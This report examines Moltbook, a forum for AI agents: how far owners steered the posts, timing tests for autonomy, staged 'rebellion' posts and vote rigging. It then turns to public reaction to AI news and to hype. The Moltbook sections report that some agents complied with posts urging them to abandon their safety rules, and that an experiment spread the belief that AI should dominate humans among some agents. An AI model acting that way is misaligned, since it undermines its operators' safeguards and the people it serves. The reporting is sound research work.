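That was a fair description of the registrations, but not necessarily of the posts. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 20,894 of about 1.6 million registered agents had posted anything by 2 February, which is not much more than one posting agent per owner. Moltbook's advertised population was therefore mostly idle accounts, and the 88-to-1 ratio of agents to owners is poor evidence about who wrote the posts.

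Some researchers believed as readily as the public that the agents were acting on their own. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), a study from the same month, described over two million registered agents and stated that "there are no human users in the interaction loop". But Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that nobody could verify whether an agent or a person had written a given post. Meta bought the forum in March anyway, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

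### Degrees of human influence

A person could write a Moltbook post by hand and submit it as an agent. An owner could also tell an agent to write something provocative about consciousness and leave the wording to the model. Or the owner could only describe the agent's personality in a file, then leave the agent alone for a week. In that last case the agent acts autonomously, though a person has shaped what it writes.

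*When Agents Talk* (2026) argues that Moltbook agents are not fully autonomous because their owners write the files that determine their beliefs, style and topics. This makes an agent more like "a programmable persona" than an independent actor, according to the paper.

Luo and colleagues measured how closely agents resembled their owners. Owners had to link each agent to a Twitter account, so the researchers could compare 10,659 agents with their owners on 43 features, such as how often they mentioned cryptocurrency or used capital letters. On 37 of the features, agents matched their own owners better than chance would explain. Most of the correlations were weak, and the strongest was 0.17, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so an owner's tweets only slightly helped predict what the agent would post. The researchers had at most ten tweets per person, which give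 only a rough picture of each owner and would make the resemblance look weaker than it is.

The resemblance between agents and their owners also appeared when the owner had written no public description for the agent. Luo and colleagues think agents may pick up their owners' interests and habits through everyday use. An agent that had spent weeks helping a cryptocurrency trader might post about cryptocurrency without being asked.

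### A test based on timing

Li tried to separate autonomous agents from human-directed ones by looking at when they posted. Li reasoned that an agent following its heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person who keeps prompting it would make the timing irregular.

The test takes all the posts by one author and calculates the gaps between them. It ignores comments, because agents may comment in reaction to something, and it drops gaps of less than a second, which are probably duplicate submissions. An author needs at least five posts, and therefore about four gaps, to be included. The test then calculates

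coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ mean gap.

The standard deviation measures how far the gaps between posts typically are from their mean. Dividing it by the mean makes it possible to compare an agent that posts every hour with one that posts every six hours.

Suppose an agent posts after gaps of 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 hours. The mean is 4.0 hours and the standard deviation about 0.08, so the coefficient of variation is 0.02. Another agent posts after gaps of 0.2, 9, 0.5 and 14.3 hours. The mean is 6.0 hours and the standard deviation about 6.9, so the coefficient is 1.15. Li classified authors with coefficients below 0.5 as autonomous and those with coefficients above 1.0 as human-influenced.

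| Coefficient of variation | Li's classification | Authors | Share of classifiable authors | Share of all authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% | 2.7% |
| 0.5–1.0 | Ambiguous | 2,941 | 29.9% | 5.3% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% | 9.6% |
| Fewer than five posts | None | 46,094 | – | 82.4% |

Li then looked for the origins of six phenomena that had attracted attention: talk of consciousness, Crustafarianism, anti-human manifestos, cryptocurrency promotion, secret languages and the phrase "my human". For each, Li found the earliest post or comment with certain keywords, checked the timing of its author's posts, and compared how common the topic was before and after the site shut down for a few days in early February.

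Li traced none of the six phenomena to a clearly autonomous agent. The accounts that first wrote about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency all posted at irregular intervals. The first anti-human post came from an account in the ambiguous group. Such posts became about seven times rarer after the shutdown, however, which Li took as a sign that they had depended on human effort. The origin of the secret languages was unclear. The phrase "my human" probably came from Moltbook itself, whose instructions suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today". Li concluded that the dramatic content was overwhelmingly human-driven.

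### What irregular timing can and can't show

Only 9,838 of the 55,932 authors posted often enough to be classified. The familiar figures of 15.3% and 54.8% apply to that group, and nobody knows how the other 82% would have been classified.

An agent can post at irregular times without human intervention. Lewis points out that an agent may wake early because someone mentioned it, decide not to post, or stop because its owner closed a laptop or ran out of credit. If an agent wakes exactly every four hours and has a one-in-four chance of posting each time, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts will approach √(1 − 0.25), or about 0.87, over a long period. Li's test would classify that agent as ambiguous even though no person had intervened.

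A single interruption can have a larger effect. Nine gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours, Li's estimate of the shutdown's length, give a coefficient of 1.58. Li describes no correction for the shutdown, so some perfectly regular agents may have ended up in the human-influenced group only because the site went offline.

For authors with few posts, the class can also depend on which formula is used. The coefficient of 1.15 in the example above uses the standard formula for a sample, which divides the sum of squared deviations by three when there are four gaps. Some statistical software defaults to dividing by four, which would lower the coefficient to 0.99 and move the author from human-influenced to ambiguous.

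Regular timing doesn't prove autonomy either, because a person can schedule spam. In one group of similar posts about creating a cryptocurrency called CLAW, Li classified 64% as autonomous. Zhang and colleagues found that a coordinated operation had posted the same message for creating CLAW tokens 2,411 times under 136 agent names. If the two sets of posts overlap, the timing test classified a person's bulk posting as autonomous.

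Luo and colleagues found that the share of agents flagged as human-influenced depended heavily on the test. When they applied Li's upper threshold to the 4,197 agents in their sample with at least three posts, it flagged 51%. Their other test flagged the 22% of these agents that showed at least three of four signs of a human schedule: few posts at night, a silence of more than 12 hours, very uneven activity from hour to hour, and posting almost only at weekends.

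Researchers disagree about whether agents' activity followed a human daily schedule. Zhang and colleagues saw peaks during the North American and European working day and inferred that people were running most agents interactively. Luo and colleagues concluded that posting was mostly automated because it was spread almost evenly around the clock, scoring 0.984 on a scale where 1 is perfectly even. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because a smooth daily cycle whose busiest hour has about two and a half times as many posts as its quietest would also score about 0.984. A daily cycle could also arise because people switch their computers off at night, even if they never tell their agents what to write.

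### Evidence that should have confirmed the test

Li had no posts known to be autonomous or human-directed to check the method against, so the support had to be indirect. For one check, Li compared the timing classes with features of the text, such as promotional language and phrases suggesting that an agent had just completed an assigned task, and found no significant relationship. Li interprets this as a sign that timing and content capture different aspects of human influence. That is possible, but the result also means that the content doesn't support the timing test.

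The main check was the shutdown, when Moltbook reset the agents' login credentials. When the site came back, 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. Li argues that human-operated agents were quicker to return. But by Li's account, every agent needed a human to reconnect it, so a quick return is mainly evidence that the owner was paying attention, and that owner could still have let the agent choose its own topics.

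Li's account of the shutdown is also inconsistent. Elsewhere in the paper, Li writes that heartbeat-driven agents need no reconfiguration and resume before the human operators do. The stated start and end times are 68 hours apart, not 44. Lewis also quotes posts dated 1 and 2 February, when the site should have been offline. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

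The finding about the six phenomena is also weaker than it sounds. Li could classify the first author for only four of them. If those four had been random picks from the classifiable authors, the chance that none was autonomous would still have been 0.847^4, or about 51%.

The declines after the shutdown are inconclusive. All six topics became less common. Even "my human", which Li attributes to the platform's instructions, fell almost fourfold. Promotional posts made up a larger share of the forum after the restart, and the novelty of talking about consciousness may have worn off.

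One of the posts Li attributes to a human may have come from an automated account. Li traces the talk of consciousness to a post about "error correction" in several fields and considers the post too sophisticated to have arisen without careful human composition. The description matches a post by Dominus. Lewis found that, on the night of that post, Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. Nobody can type that fast, so software must have submitted the comments. Dominus's owner may still have told it what to write about, but the post's sophistication is poor evidence of that, since language models can easily write about error correction in several fields.

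### Why so many agents wrote about consciousness

Readers tended to think either that the agents were becoming conscious or that a person was playing a trick, but the text supplied to the model offers another explanation. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined everything that OpenClaw gave the language model each time one typical agent acted. That input included about 25,300 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions, personality files and stored history, so a 200-token forum post made up less than 1% of the total.

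The personality files contained a lot of material about existence. The standard SOUL.md included the lines "You're becoming someone" and "Each session you wake up fresh; these files are your memory". Language models are trained on many human texts about death and memory loss, so a model told that it forgets everything between sessions will predictably write about whether it survives from one session to the next.

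Dube and colleagues inspected only one agent's configuration files, which owners could change. Still, their explanation shows that an agent could write anxiously about its own existence even if no one requested the post and the agent felt nothing. People who saw a mind in such posts were reacting to a style that the software's developers had asked for, much as viewers react to a robot's face.

Laboratory experiments can show more because researchers know exactly what humans have told each agent. Papadopoulos and colleagues put six agents to work on a shared coding project, gave one of them a belief to spread, and allowed it only to send messages. They counted another agent as converted if it later advocated the belief in its own memory file. A separate model repeatedly rewrote the instructions of the agent spreading the belief to make the belief spread better.

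Concern for whales spread among agents using Google's Gemini 3 Flash and among those using Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The belief that AI should dominate humans spread among the Gemini agents, but not among those using Claude Haiku 4.5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Talk of consciousness and "resonance" kept appearing in the rewritten instructions, largely regardless of the belief. Ideas can therefore pass between agents without a person relaying them, although people planted the first one here. A short warning in the agents' instructions stopped almost all of the spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

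### A society with few conversations

Several studies looked at what the agents did as a group. Zhang and colleagues report that the agents spontaneously developed governance, trade, religion and group identities within three to five days. Agents also responded to manipulation attempts, such as posts urging them to abandon their safety rules. About 7.5% of the responses were warnings or reports, 4.9% went along with the manipulation, and 17% discussed it as an interesting philosophical idea.

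The warnings are a sign of something like a social norm. The evidence for institutions is weaker because it comes from counting keywords, and an agent can write about government without taking part in one. Nearly half of the communities on Moltbook went silent within an hour of their creation.

The agents also rarely had conversations. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found that in the forum's first three and a half days, 93.5% of comments received no reply and 34.1% of messages were exact copies of others. Dube and colleagues followed the forum for 23 days and found that 94.7% of comments responded to a post rather than to another comment. The most active 1% of agents produced 76% of all posts and comments.

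Estimates of how often agents replied to those who had replied to them range from 1.1% to 19.7%, partly because the researchers counted differently. Holtz found 19.7% by counting links, so two agents who answered each other counted twice. Zhang and colleagues counted each pair once and found 4.1%. Counted their way, Holtz's figure would be about 11%. Li found 1.1% but used only about an eighth of the comments, so must have missed many replies. All of these estimates are below the 30–70% that Holtz cites for some human social networks.

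The software's design largely explains why conversations between agents on Moltbook were short and generic. According to Dube and colleagues, agents did not automatically save what they read on the forum, so an agent that ran again four hours later had usually lost the conversation. Moltbook's instructions also told agents to prioritize engaging with others over creating posts, which encouraged quick, generic comments. With better memory, the same language models might have produced longer conversations.

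### What was staged, what was real and what nobody can tell

Someone clearly staged much of the forum's most visible rebellion. Li found that four accounts (EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone) had written 32% of all comments collected up to 5 February, and nearly all of theirs were posted that day. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds. Li attributes all four to a single operator, although their comments varied more than one would expect from one script.

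Three of those accounts also wrote three of the four highest-scoring posts in the data Zhang and colleagues used. One of these posts, "Awakening Code: Breaking Free from Human Chains", scored 719,000, although only about 27,000 agents appear in the data. A forum post had described a flaw that let an agent vote repeatedly, and included code that sent 50 votes at once. The scores are therefore not evidence that hundreds of thousands of agents wanted to break free from humans.

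Other activity was real in the sense that software wrote it and responded to other software. According to Holtz, half of all posts that received a comment got their first one within 24 seconds, too fast for people to have read and answered most of them by hand. One agent, eudaemon_0, wrote 6,224 comments in eleven days. Two of them, each more than 700 characters long, appeared less than a thousandth of a second apart. A spam script could post just as fast, but eudaemon_0 also engaged with specific arguments.

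Lewis traces how one of those arguments spread. AI-Noon, an agent that assists a Muslim household in Singapore, suggested that the *isnād* was an early form of error correction. An isnād is the chain of people who passed on a saying of the Prophet Muhammad, and Islamic scholars check the reliability of each person in it. Within a day or so, eudaemon_0 used the idea to discuss how agents could trust information, and the idea later became a proposal for vetting software that agents shared. Another agent applied it to its own memory files.

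The term, which described an idea about keeping track of sources, appeared in 4,618 posts and comments by other agents. Of these, 1,431 named eudaemon_0 and only 34 named AI-Noon, the agent that had introduced the idea. It came from a human tradition that AI-Noon's owner had built into its instructions. The later uses look like agents adapting what they had read, though some owners may have encouraged the agents.

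Readers can rarely tell from a single post whether an agent acted on its own initiative or on its owner's instruction. *Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) argues that better detection software can't solve this, because a private instruction could have produced the same text, timing and votes. If an agent reacts to news faster than a person could type an instruction, that is some evidence of autonomy, but a slower reaction isn't evidence either way.

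Researchers can still compare large groups of agents. A platform could make individual cases easier to judge by publishing each agent's instructions, which Zerhoudi and colleagues think would partly solve the problem. On Moltbook, owners kept those instructions private, so readers could see what Dominus wrote about its experience but not what its owner had told it beforehand.

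## Why do different groups read the same AI news differently?

People want different things from AI news. When a company announces that its model has solved a famous problem, a mathematician may check whether the solution is new, a programmer may try the model on some code, and a truck driver may wonder how long trucking jobs will last. They can all understand the announcement correctly and still disagree about whether it is important or good news.

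Researchers have analysed large collections of posts about a few AI products, which allows some comparison between groups. A single striking post from a forum for enthusiasts, programmers or people interested in AI safety may not be typical of the people who write there.

### Who talked about ChatGPT, and when

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free website on 30 November 2022. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) describes the launch as a staged media event that the public could take part in. Users provided most of the demonstrations by posting the chatbot's cleverest and silliest answers. While a robotics company chooses which take of its robot to publish, ChatGPT's users chose their own tests, so a programmer who asked for code and a novelist who asked for a short story saw different demonstrations.

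Rauchfleisch and colleagues analysed 3.8 million tweets that 1.6 million users in 117 countries posted between ChatGPT's launch and 1 February 2023. They used a language model to label each tweet's attitude to ChatGPT and to work out users' countries and occupations from their profiles. About 31% of the tweets were positive, 51% neutral and 18% negative.

People whose jobs require more programming skill joined the discussion earlier, and people whose jobs require more writing joined later. Each extra unit on the study's scale of writing skill was associated with about 10% lower odds that a tweet was positive rather than neutral, while each extra unit of mathematical skill was associated with about 9% higher odds. After a user tweeted on 10 December about publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools, many writers, editors and art directors replied angrily.

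Reactions also differed by country. Users in individualist countries joined earlier but were more negative, although the researchers had predicted they would be more positive. Users in countries that score high on discomfort with uncertainty were less positive but no slower to join. Those scores describe whole countries, so they can't show why a particular person liked or disliked ChatGPT.

The Twitter discussion of ChatGPT became more critical over time. Rauchfleisch and colleagues attribute this mainly to sceptical newcomers rather than to early users changing their minds. Their calculation averages each user's attitude over the whole period, so it can show that latecomers were less positive but not whether early users became less keen. Still, someone reading Twitter that January could easily have thought that people were turning against ChatGPT when many of the critics had only just joined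 the discussion.

### Commenters and users of Social.AI

The app Social.AI looks like an ordinary social network, but every account except the user's own is an AI agent. In *When Nobody Around Is Real*, Yu, Wu and Lan (2026) compared what people wrote about the app in public with what new users recorded in private. They sorted 883 comments from Reddit, Twitter, Instagram, YouTube, app reviews and news sites. They also asked 20 people, recruited through a US university and by word of mouth, to use the app for seven days and keep a diary.

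Brief praise outnumbered brief disapproval in the comments by 96 to 67, but 238 comments raised some kind of risk. The diaries also contained plenty of complaints, but about different things. Each half of the table is ordered from most to least common.

| Risk raised in public comments | Comments | Bad experience in the diaries | Mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots will drown out people online | 86 | The replies are all alike | 80 |
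| The companionship is an illusion | 72 | The emotional connection is shallow | 41 |
| Someone could exploit or harm users | 37 | There are too many replies to read | 13 |
| People can't tell who is human | 28 | The agents create pressure to respond | 7 |
| Real social life will suffer | 15 | It feels wrong that the agents exist to serve the user | 7 |

Most of the diary writers did not think the public's worries were severe, partly because they could stop using the app whenever they liked. Several enjoyed the attention at first, and one felt "like a celebrity". By the fifth day, another felt lonelier than he would have without the app.

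The commenters often asked what would happen to the internet if millions of people used such apps, which nobody can discover by using one for a week. The diary writers knew how quickly the replies became tedious, which is hard to tell from a description. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of direct use. Some commenters had used the app, the diary writers were mostly under 35, and the daily questions about their emotions would have steered them towards personal experience.

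### The Erdős problems in October 2025

Paul Erdős was a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of problems, many of them easy to state and hard to solve. The mathematician Thomas Bloom lists about 1,000 of them on a website and marks each as open or solved.

In October 2025, people at OpenAI used GPT-5 to look for solutions to problems on a list of Erdős problems. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* shows how the claims became stronger from post to post. The mathematician Mark Sellke wrote about ten problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

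Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. GPT-5 had "found solutions" only by locating such papers. According to *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode "embarrassing", Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had repeated the claim apologised.

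Mathematicians separated the false claim from the useful result. Bloom said GPT-5's ability to search the literature was already impressive and needed no exaggeration. The Decoder reports that the prominent mathematician Terence Tao also thought AI was most immediately useful for saving time on tasks such as literature searches. It also quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, joking that OpenAI had been "Hoisted by their own GPTards". Hassabis and LeCun were right that OpenAI had made a mistake, though both worked for its competitors and had reasons to enjoy it.

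Some critics drew a much larger conclusion from the blunder. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that GPT-5 had "regurgitated" answers from the internet and that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was "looking ever fuzzier". The blunder was good evidence that OpenAI's staff announced results carelessly, but weak evidence about what the next models would be able to do.

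### AI mathematics in 2026

AI systems soon began solving Erdős problems that were still open. According to The Decoder, people and AI systems, working separately or together, solved about 50 problems on Bloom's list in early 2026. Several solutions were short and fairly easy. Bloom noticed that some mathematicians had started to dismiss all Erdős problems as amusing novelties, apparently because AI had solved the simple ones.

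On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture on the unit distance problem. The conjecture set a limit on how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and the model found arrangements that exceed it. This time OpenAI showed the result to several mathematicians before the announcement and published their reactions, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026). Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, called it "a milestone in AI mathematics". Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said it was the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself.

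In September, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The proof solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and mathematicians argued over how much credit people deserved. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved another of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers.

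Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. A day later, independent mathematicians reported that several checking programs had accepted the whole proof. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version had run to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

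Because the proof was so long, mathematicians had a result they could not yet explain. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Alpöge and Claude had settled the question for people who mainly wanted to know whether the hypothesis holds, but people who study mathematics to understand why things are true still had almost all of the work ahead of them.

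The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) strongly expresses the second view. The group argued that no human understood the proof or could take responsibility for it, and that AI companies were using such milestones as publicity while gaining too much power over science. It also said that no mathematician could be fully certain the proof was correct, but the independent checks greatly weakened that objection. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, propose that a proof must be something people can share and learn from, which would exclude Alpöge's 17 million lines. Their definition captures much of what mathematicians value, but adopting it would not change whether the Riemann hypothesis is true.

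Other mathematicians gave the AI more credit. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking. The AI commentator Romero (2026) responded with *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. McBurnett took a more practical approach to an earlier batch of proofs from OpenAI. He did not understand any of the mathematics, but he downloaded all the proofs written in Lean and ran his own checks.

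People who worry about AI safety saw the proof as a warning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, called the Riemann hypothesis the "coal mine canary" that people had named in advance (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). He expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including building better AI. Lean can verify a proof with certainty, but testing whether a new training method produces a better model can take an expensive experiment, and the answer depends on what "better" means. Some parts of AI research are much easier to test than others, so the proof supports his concern but doesn't show how far the methods will carry over.

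### Did the first episode affect the second?

The October mistake does not seem to have shaped the main objections to the Riemann proof. The Association for Human Mathematics complained about understanding and power, and De Toffoli and Duede about the meaning of "proof". Neither objection depends on believing that Claude copied an old solution, and there was none to copy. The two cases also involved different companies. Above all, readers in October had to take Weil's word for what GPT-5 had done, while anyone with the right software and a powerful enough computer could check Alpöge's files.

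Many people still shared a supposed debunking of the Riemann proof, which Singal (2026) describes in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*. Some may have remembered October 2025, while others may have disliked AI companies or enjoyed the story, and one anecdote isn't enough to tell which. There is better evidence that AI's real successes affected how people saw later ones, since Bloom blamed easy solutions for the new disdain for Erdős problems. OpenAI consulted mathematicians before its May announcement, perhaps because it had learned from October, though a careful company would have done so anyway.

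### What representative surveys find

Surveys of randomly selected people include those who never post about AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast in September. The share was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) found almost the same overall share in February. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead asked people to compare the pace of AI development with their own expectations.

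| Survey in 2026 | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | 5,119 | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing..." | Too quickly 63%, about the right pace 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
| Quinnipiac University, 19–23 March | 1,397 | Is AI development moving faster than you expected, not as fast, or about as fast? | Faster 51%, about as fast 38%, not as fast 8% |
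| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly, or at about the right pace? (paraphrased) | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, and 16% chose it. Nearly everyone in AP-NORC's poll chose one of its three answers. The share who said "too fast" was almost the same in both polls, which suggests that most people without a firm view will choose an answer other than "too fast" if they have to pick.

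Question wording matters more when polls ask about feelings toward AI. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. 9% were more excited, 52% were more concerned and 37% felt both equally. The June 2025 figures were nearly identical (10%, 50% and 38%). Quinnipiac asked "How excited are you about AI" and "How concerned are you about AI" as separate questions, and 35% were at least somewhat excited while 80% were at least somewhat concerned. Those shares total 115%, so at least 15% of adults must have been both. A reporter could truthfully write that 9% of Americans are more excited than concerned about AI, or that 35% are excited about it.

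Other questions show opinion getting worse. The share of adults who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans, especially young adults, had become less favourable towards AI after two years of improving attitudes. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development to rapid development in December 2025. The question set managing risks against staying ahead of countries like China, so it measured which goal voters preferred rather than their general enthusiasm for AI.

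### Why online opinion and survey opinion diverge

People who post about AI differ from people who don't. Computer programmers contributed about 14% of the ChatGPT discussion among users whose jobs Rauchfleisch and colleagues could identify, many times their share of the workforce. Two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, when Twitter was full of posts about it, only 26% of US adults told Pew they had heard or read a lot about AI of any kind, and 15% had heard nothing at all. Mild opinions are also underrepresented online, as they are in the comments under robot videos. Someone who is equally excited and concerned has little reason to post, but counts as much as anyone else in a survey.

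The public may barely notice the most famous demonstrations. In February 2026, less than three weeks after Moltbook opened, Pew asked people for the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%. Robots and science fiction together made up 8% of answers, and AI agents less than half a percent.

Online arguments and surveys also tend to address different questions. Commenters argue about whether a result is real or impressive, while pollsters mostly ask whether AI will be good for people. Someone can be worried about AI because they think it works. Only 8% of Quinnipiac's respondents said that progress was slower than they had expected, so disappointment can't explain much of the public's concern. (When people expect AGI is a separate question, and none of these surveys asked it.)

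### What explains the differences?

Expertise helps most with questions of fact. Bloom spotted the error in Weil's claim because he knew what "open" meant on his own website. Expertise did less to settle what the Riemann proof was worth, since that depends on what people want from mathematics. Among the general public, people who say they know more about AI are more likely to be excited about it and also more likely to be very concerned. Of those who told Quinnipiac they knew a great deal about AI, 44% were excited and 50% were very concerned. Of those who knew hardly anything, 12% were excited and 31% were very concerned. Respondents rated their own knowledge, so some may have overestimated it.

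People who use AI themselves tend to view it more favourably. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,320 US adults in June and July what effect AI would have on the country over the next ten years. It defined heavy users as people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month.

| Group | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Non-users | 9% | 54% |
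| Light users | 14% | 40% |
| Heavy users | 29% | 29% |
| Aged 18–29 | 11% | 47% |
| Aged 65 and over | 21% | 30% |

Using AI may make people like it more, but people who already like it are also more likely to use it. Age complicates both explanations, because adults under 30 were much more likely than those over 65 to be heavy users (37% against 21%) but were also more pessimistic. On some topics, heavy users and non-users had almost the same views. About 57% of heavy users and 58% of non-users expected AI to be bad for jobs, and nearly seven in ten of each group expected it to be bad for privacy.

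Material interest fits how writers reacted to ChatGPT. It also fits the worry of Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver who told the Associated Press he could imagine self-driving trucks running on the highway day and night (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). But material interest can't be the whole explanation. Programmers were early to discuss ChatGPT even though it could write code. In Quinnipiac's poll, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of workers were concerned that their own might become obsolete. White-collar and blue-collar workers made almost the same forecast about jobs in general, although language models so far do far more office work than manual work.

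Prior belief seems to matter a great deal. Annenberg ran surveys in early spring and summer, interviewing most of the same people both times. Their answers about AI's effect on the country correlated fairly strongly, at 0.64. OpenAI announced the unit distance result between the surveys, but the share of pessimists did not change detectably. Over the same months, opposition to building data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61%. A proposed data centre nearby may affect people's opinions more than a mathematical proof does.

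Party loyalty may be another source of prior belief. In a poll from late May and early June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points. By September, AP-NORC found a gap of 22 points. Donald Trump had publicly resisted calls for a slowdown by then, which may have influenced Republicans. But the two pollsters used different samples and questions, so the gap may have grown less than these figures suggest.

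Differences in what each platform promotes are the hardest explanation to test from outside, because companies rarely reveal how they choose which posts to show. Platforms also make it easy to react to a title without reading the rest. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, made fun of critics who had used "stochastic parrots" to suggest that language models only string words together. Many people on social media took the title literally and attacked him for insulting the models.

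## How do companies, investors and critics turn demonstrations into expectations?

Companies demonstrate AI partly to raise money for systems they haven't built yet. An investor who watches a robot fold a shirt is deciding whether to buy part of a company that might sell useful robots in five years. Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that promises matter most at this stage, before anyone has shown that a technology is useful, because developers still have to keep investors interested. Critics, journalists and governments spread the expectations further, sometimes while trying to deflate them.

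### How a promise becomes a plan

The sociology of expectations studies what promises about technology lead people to do, whether or not the promises come true. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) defines technological expectations as "real-time representations of future technological situations and capabilities", meaning pictures of the future that people act on today.

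Harro van Lente, who wrote that paper with Borup, had described in the 1990s how such a picture can turn into an obligation. A company promises that a technology will be able to do something. If funders believe it, they give the developers money and a few years to work without having to make a profit. The promise then becomes a requirement that the developers have to meet to keep their funding, and suppliers and competitors plan around it because they can't risk being unprepared. All that work makes the promised result more likely.

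Moore's law is the standard example of a prediction that came true partly because companies acted on it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who went on to cofound Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year. He later changed this to every two years. Chipmakers came to use the prediction as a timetable, and a firm that made chip-printing machines had to have the next generation ready on time or lose its customers to a firm that did.

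Something similar has happened in AI. In 2020 OpenAI researchers reported that language models improved predictably as they got larger. Investors paid for more computers, the larger models did perform better, and their success helped raise more money. In 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in one funding round, a record for a private technology company.

Belief alone can't make a prediction come true, though. Chips kept improving because physics allowed it, and no amount of investment would produce a perpetual-motion machine. The Expectations Network, a group of researchers founded in 2002, observes that early hype about a field often far exceeds the results. A prediction can also lead people to prevent the predicted outcome. If experts warn that hackers will soon be able to break a code, companies may replace it in time, and the warning will then look like hype.

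Venture capitalists, who invest in risky young companies, can also profit from backing promises that will probably fail. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of ten companies. If nine fail and the other returns $300 million, the fund has tripled its money. So it can sensibly back a promise it considers 90% likely to fail. People who read about the investment may conclude that experts expect the promise to come true.

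### Is AGI too vague to refute?

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that AGI attracts what he calls deep hype, which promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time. Ordinary hype is about a product or breakthrough and fades when people are disappointed, but deep hype can avoid disappointment indefinitely because its promise is "nearly impossible to verify in the present".

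Belsunces Gonçalves starts from the fact that nobody agrees on what AGI is, what it will be used for, when it will arrive or how it will make money. Promoters can therefore promise different things to different people and change the promises later. They fill the gaps with "sociotechnical fictions", imagined technologies that people treat almost as facts because scientists and engineers describe them. Venture capitalists benefit from this uncertainty because they can earn large returns from technologies that don't exist yet. Promises of abundance and warnings of extinction both make AGI seem inevitable and present the heads of AI companies as the people who should manage it. He concludes that deep hype moves control over the future of AI from democratic governments to private companies.

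The claim that AI leaders' forecasts are vague is partly right. In September 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. That could mean 2,000 days (March 2030) or 5,000 days (2038). A month later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or take much longer, which is consistent with any arrival date after 2025.

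But Amodei's essay also listed things such a system would be able to do, including proving unsolved theorems and writing difficult software from scratch. Outsiders can check these one at a time, and AI systems have since proved unsolved theorems. Anyone can also test Jensen Huang's January 2026 claim that humanoid robots would reach human-level ability within the year, which looks likely to turn out to be wrong.

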